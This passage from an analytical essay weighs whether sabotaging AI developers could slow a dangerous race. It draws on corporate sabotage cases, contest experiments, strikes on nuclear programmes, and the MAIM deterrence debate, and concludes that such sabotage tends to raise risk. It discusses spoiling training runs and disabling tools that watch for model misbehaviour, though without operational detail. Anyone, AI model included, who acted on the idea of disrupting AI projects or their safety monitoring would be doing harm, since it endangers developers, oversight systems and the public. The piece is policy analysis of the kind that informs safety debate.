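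British Airways settled in January 1993. It apologised in court, paid £500,000 to Branson and £110,000 to his airline, and agreed to pay legal costs of up to £3 million. No judge ruled on the tactics. Virgin stayed in business, and although the payments were small for an airline of British Airways' size, the affair embarrassed the company for years.

*Alcatel USA, Inc. v. DGI Technologies, Inc* (Wiener, 1999) describes how DSC, an American telephone company, tried to disable a competitor's product. DSC made switches that route long-distance calls, and a newcomer called DGI designed circuit cards that expanded them. DSC threatened to change its switches' software so that DGI's cards would stop working. It then installed such a change, but the change never worked.

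A jury found that both companies had behaved badly, and the trial court awarded about $11 million to each. The appeals court cancelled DGI's award. The software change had not disabled any cards, and DGI had not shown that the threat deterred any customers. DSC also had a legitimate reason to worry about untested cards in complicated switches, and it gave up the attempt within 18 months. DGI had meanwhile used deception to copy DSC's software at a customer's office.

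This ruling would be a weak defense for a saboteur, because DSC changed its own software, which it only licensed to customers, and did no damage. A cloud company that secretly made one developer's training runs fail would be ruining work the developer had paid for, and could hardly claim to be protecting its own machines.

The closest case in AI involves an insider at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In August 2024 the company dismissed Tian Keyu, a doctoral intern. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that Tian had tampered with a model-training project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. It sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China (The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, 2024). No ruling appears to be public.

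Nobody outside ByteDance knows how much damage there was. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gave a figure of $10 million. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, ByteDance dismissed rumours of losses on that scale and said its official projects were unaffected. In December, a paper Tian had written with ByteDance colleagues won an award at a leading AI conference (Xu, 2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*).

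If the allegations are true, one junior employee disrupted a training project over two months. But the motive was a grievance rather than safety or competition, and ByteDance says the company as a whole lost no time.

### Sabotage in experiments

Successful saboteurs stay hidden, so known cases are a biased sample. Economists have therefore studied sabotage in laboratory contests, where they can observe every action. In a 2015 survey, *Sabotage in Contests*, Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning.

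The theory of sabotage in contests predicts that contestants will mostly attack the strongest. Suppose three developers have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of finishing first, and that when one drops out, the other two keep their relative chances. The weakest developer's chance rises from 10% to 25% if it knocks out the strongest, but only to about 14% if it knocks out the middle one. Strong contestants may respond by hiding how good they are.

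When the weakest developer in this example removes the strongest, most of the benefit goes to the middle one, whose chance of winning rises from 30% to 75% at no risk to itself. For this reason, the economist Kai Konrad argued in 2000 that sabotage is worthwhile mainly when there are few contestants. A safety-motivated saboteur has a different worry, because the developer that gains most may be the most careless of the three.

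*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch, 2011) describes an experiment in which some participants played employers, who set the pay, and others played workers, who chose how hard to work and how much to damage each other's output. The worker with the highest remaining output earned the most. When the gap between the winner's pay and the losers' pay grew, workers worked harder but also sabotaged each other more.

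Harbring and Irlenbusch also found that people did less damage when the instructions called it "sabotage" than when they used neutral words. Someone who plans to damage a developer's computers and calls it "buying time" might reconsider if they called it "sabotage" instead.

In an earlier experiment with Matthias Kräkel and Reinhard Selten, they varied whether victims learned who had attacked them. Participants sabotaged less when victims would find out, but victims who found out tended to take revenge. Secrecy therefore protects saboteurs from retaliation and makes sabotage more common.

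A prize's effect on total effort depends on whether people expect sabotage. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm (2010) paid students to prepare letters and address envelopes, and let them judge the quality of each other's work. A prize for the best worker increased effort when students could not affect each other's scores. When students could affect the scores, they marked each other down unfairly, and they worked less because they expected the same treatment.

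That result might appeal to someone who thinks AI companies are working too fast, since developers who expected sabotage might invest less in research. But they could also cut whatever work rivals can most easily spoil or discredit, which might include shared safety tests.

These experiments also leave out most of what matters in a real attack. The rules allowed the damage, it never endangered outsiders, and participants risked only a small sum, not prison. Participants also wanted to win a prize, while a safety-motivated actor may be willing to lose everything.

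### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have tried harder than anyone to delay dangerous technologies by force. Their own criminal law rarely stops them, but international law generally forbids attacking other countries except in self-defence. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

German scientists wanted heavy water for a nuclear reactor, and a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway was their only large source. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment without hurting anybody. The Germans had the plant running again within months. American bombers attacked it in November and killed about 20 civilians. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining stock to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, and 18 people died.

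Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, and the shortage of heavy water was one reason. But the German army had already concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, so the attacks probably delayed a reactor rather than a nearly finished bomb. Their effect also depended on Germany having one main supplier of heavy water, whereas a leading AI developer spreads its work over many data centres.

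Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Amos Yadlin, one of the Israeli pilots, takes the opposite view. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes and disputes his claim that such programmes were "never fully resumed" after Israeli strikes. Yadlin is partly right, because Iraq did not rebuild the reactor. But the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed, rather than the raid, ended Iraq's secret programme, which was further along than inspectors had expected.

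Defenders of the raid can still argue that Iraq would have wanted a bomb anyway and that the reactor would have given it one sooner. Some scholars doubt that the reactor would have sped things up, because it was poorly suited to making plutonium and its foreign suppliers would probably have noticed an attempt. Nobody can settle the question, since it depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

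From about 2009, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made Iranian centrifuges break down. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials reportedly thought that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran soon replaced the machines and enriched more uranium than before. The worm also spread to computers in other countries.

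Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program also varied widely after American bombers hit three nuclear sites there in June 2025. An early US intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors within two weeks of the strikes, which made the estimates harder to check.

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) compared the results of such attacks and found no uniform effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes that a precise strike may temporarily halt a programme, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

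Iraq had no serious weapons programme before the raid, so the raid could prompt it to start one. The leading AI companies, by contrast, are already working about as fast as they can, so an attack would do less to increase their ambition. It could, however, persuade a government to take over the work and hide it. The disputed delays in the nuclear cases run to months or years, while stopping one leading AI developer in late 2026 would have held back the frontier by only a few weeks.

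### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

Some people hope that threatening sabotage could achieve more than carrying it out. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that states could deter each other from racing to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, by threatening to disable each other's projects. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

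The argument is that rivals have good reason to attack a state's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because that state might be able to overpower every other state, or might lose control of the superintelligence, which could destroy them all. Rivals also have the means to attack, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground. A government that expects its rivals to wreck such a project has less reason to start it.

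Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain what would make this arrangement stable:

- Each side can tell roughly what the other is doing, at first through spying and later through inspections.
- Neither side protects its data centres so well that the other can no longer threaten them.
- Both know what would provoke an attack. The main example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement.
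- Attacks start small and become more severe in steps, so that a government has a chance to back down.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, a state instead strikes first to stop a rival's project, and losing the project is the penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it matters little whether the victim can prove who attacked.

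Critics doubt that anyone could agree on what should provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months, and that vague threats also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. Still, AI was already speeding up its own development in 2026 while people remained involved, so a state could get very close to a recursion without clearly starting one.

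Seeing what a rival is doing is also difficult. MIRI argues in its essay that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of attack to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr warns that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal.

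A third doubt is whether sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and an attack on hardware is unlikely to reach all of it. Abecassis reports that players in war games about AI often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. A government that expects to dominate the world may accept a delay. To deter it, rivals might have to threaten things other than AI projects, which would make a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

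The threat may not be believable either. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The proposal does have some historical support. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear facilities, and found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not deter states that felt gravely threatened. But almost none of the states attacked had nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both do.

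Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is the leader. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these guesses gives about 25%, but the result would be 15% if all three were ten percentage points lower and 39% if all three were ten points higher.

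MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Barnett and Scher note that a developer's defences would have to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing its models, yet weak enough to let foreign states watch and disrupt its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence, unlike a race, could slow both sides, but if defences against covert sabotage improve, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

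Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its own society harder to damage. This would reduce the danger of war but would not slow anybody down.

The argument for MAIM doesn't apply to private saboteurs. Deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat, and a company that announced one would be admitting that it planned a crime. If an American company secretly damaged a Chinese developer's computers, the Chinese government might also blame the United States and retaliate.

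### What a well-meant saboteur would damage

Sabotage can increase the danger from an AI developer in several ways, even when the saboteur is right that the developer is dangerous, has no commercial interest in stopping it, accepts the risk of prison, and has no milder means that would work. Under those conditions, the defensive argument might seem to favour an attack.

A sabotaged developer may retaliate. American law does not let a company hack back, but a company that believes a rival attacked it may do so anyway, or ask its government to. It may also suspect the wrong rival, and abandon its own restraint because it thinks that rival has started to race.

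A sabotaged developer will almost certainly become more secretive. Some of that secrecy would help, because better security makes models harder to steal. But a frightened developer may also stop sharing test results and restrict what its own staff can see, so fewer people could notice a danger. AI companies could also come to treat outside evaluators as Iran treated nuclear inspectors in 2025. If one of the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside frontier companies was a saboteur, companies would have a good excuse to shut them all out.

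Other people who worry about AI would share the blame for sabotage. After the alleged attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Pause AI had to explain that the suspect had never been a member. A saboteur who did belong to a safety group would do it far more harm. Officials might investigate its donors, companies might refuse to hire its members, and legislators might hesitate to publicly support its proposals. Sabotage could therefore prevent a law that would have slowed every developer.

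Finally, an attack may damage the systems that keep the developer's models safe. The same computers often run both training and safety tests, and an outsider can't know exactly which systems depend on which. A crude attack might disable the tools that watch for misbehaviour while a model keeps running. A subtle one might change how a model behaves, and researchers could spend months studying a planted fault. The developer may also cut safety tests to catch up once it discovers the lost time, though there is only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

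As with the loss of a safety team, even a small increase in the developer's own risk could outweigh the benefit of a short delay. The saboteur may never learn of the increase, and if they do, they can't easily warn the developer without admitting to a crime.
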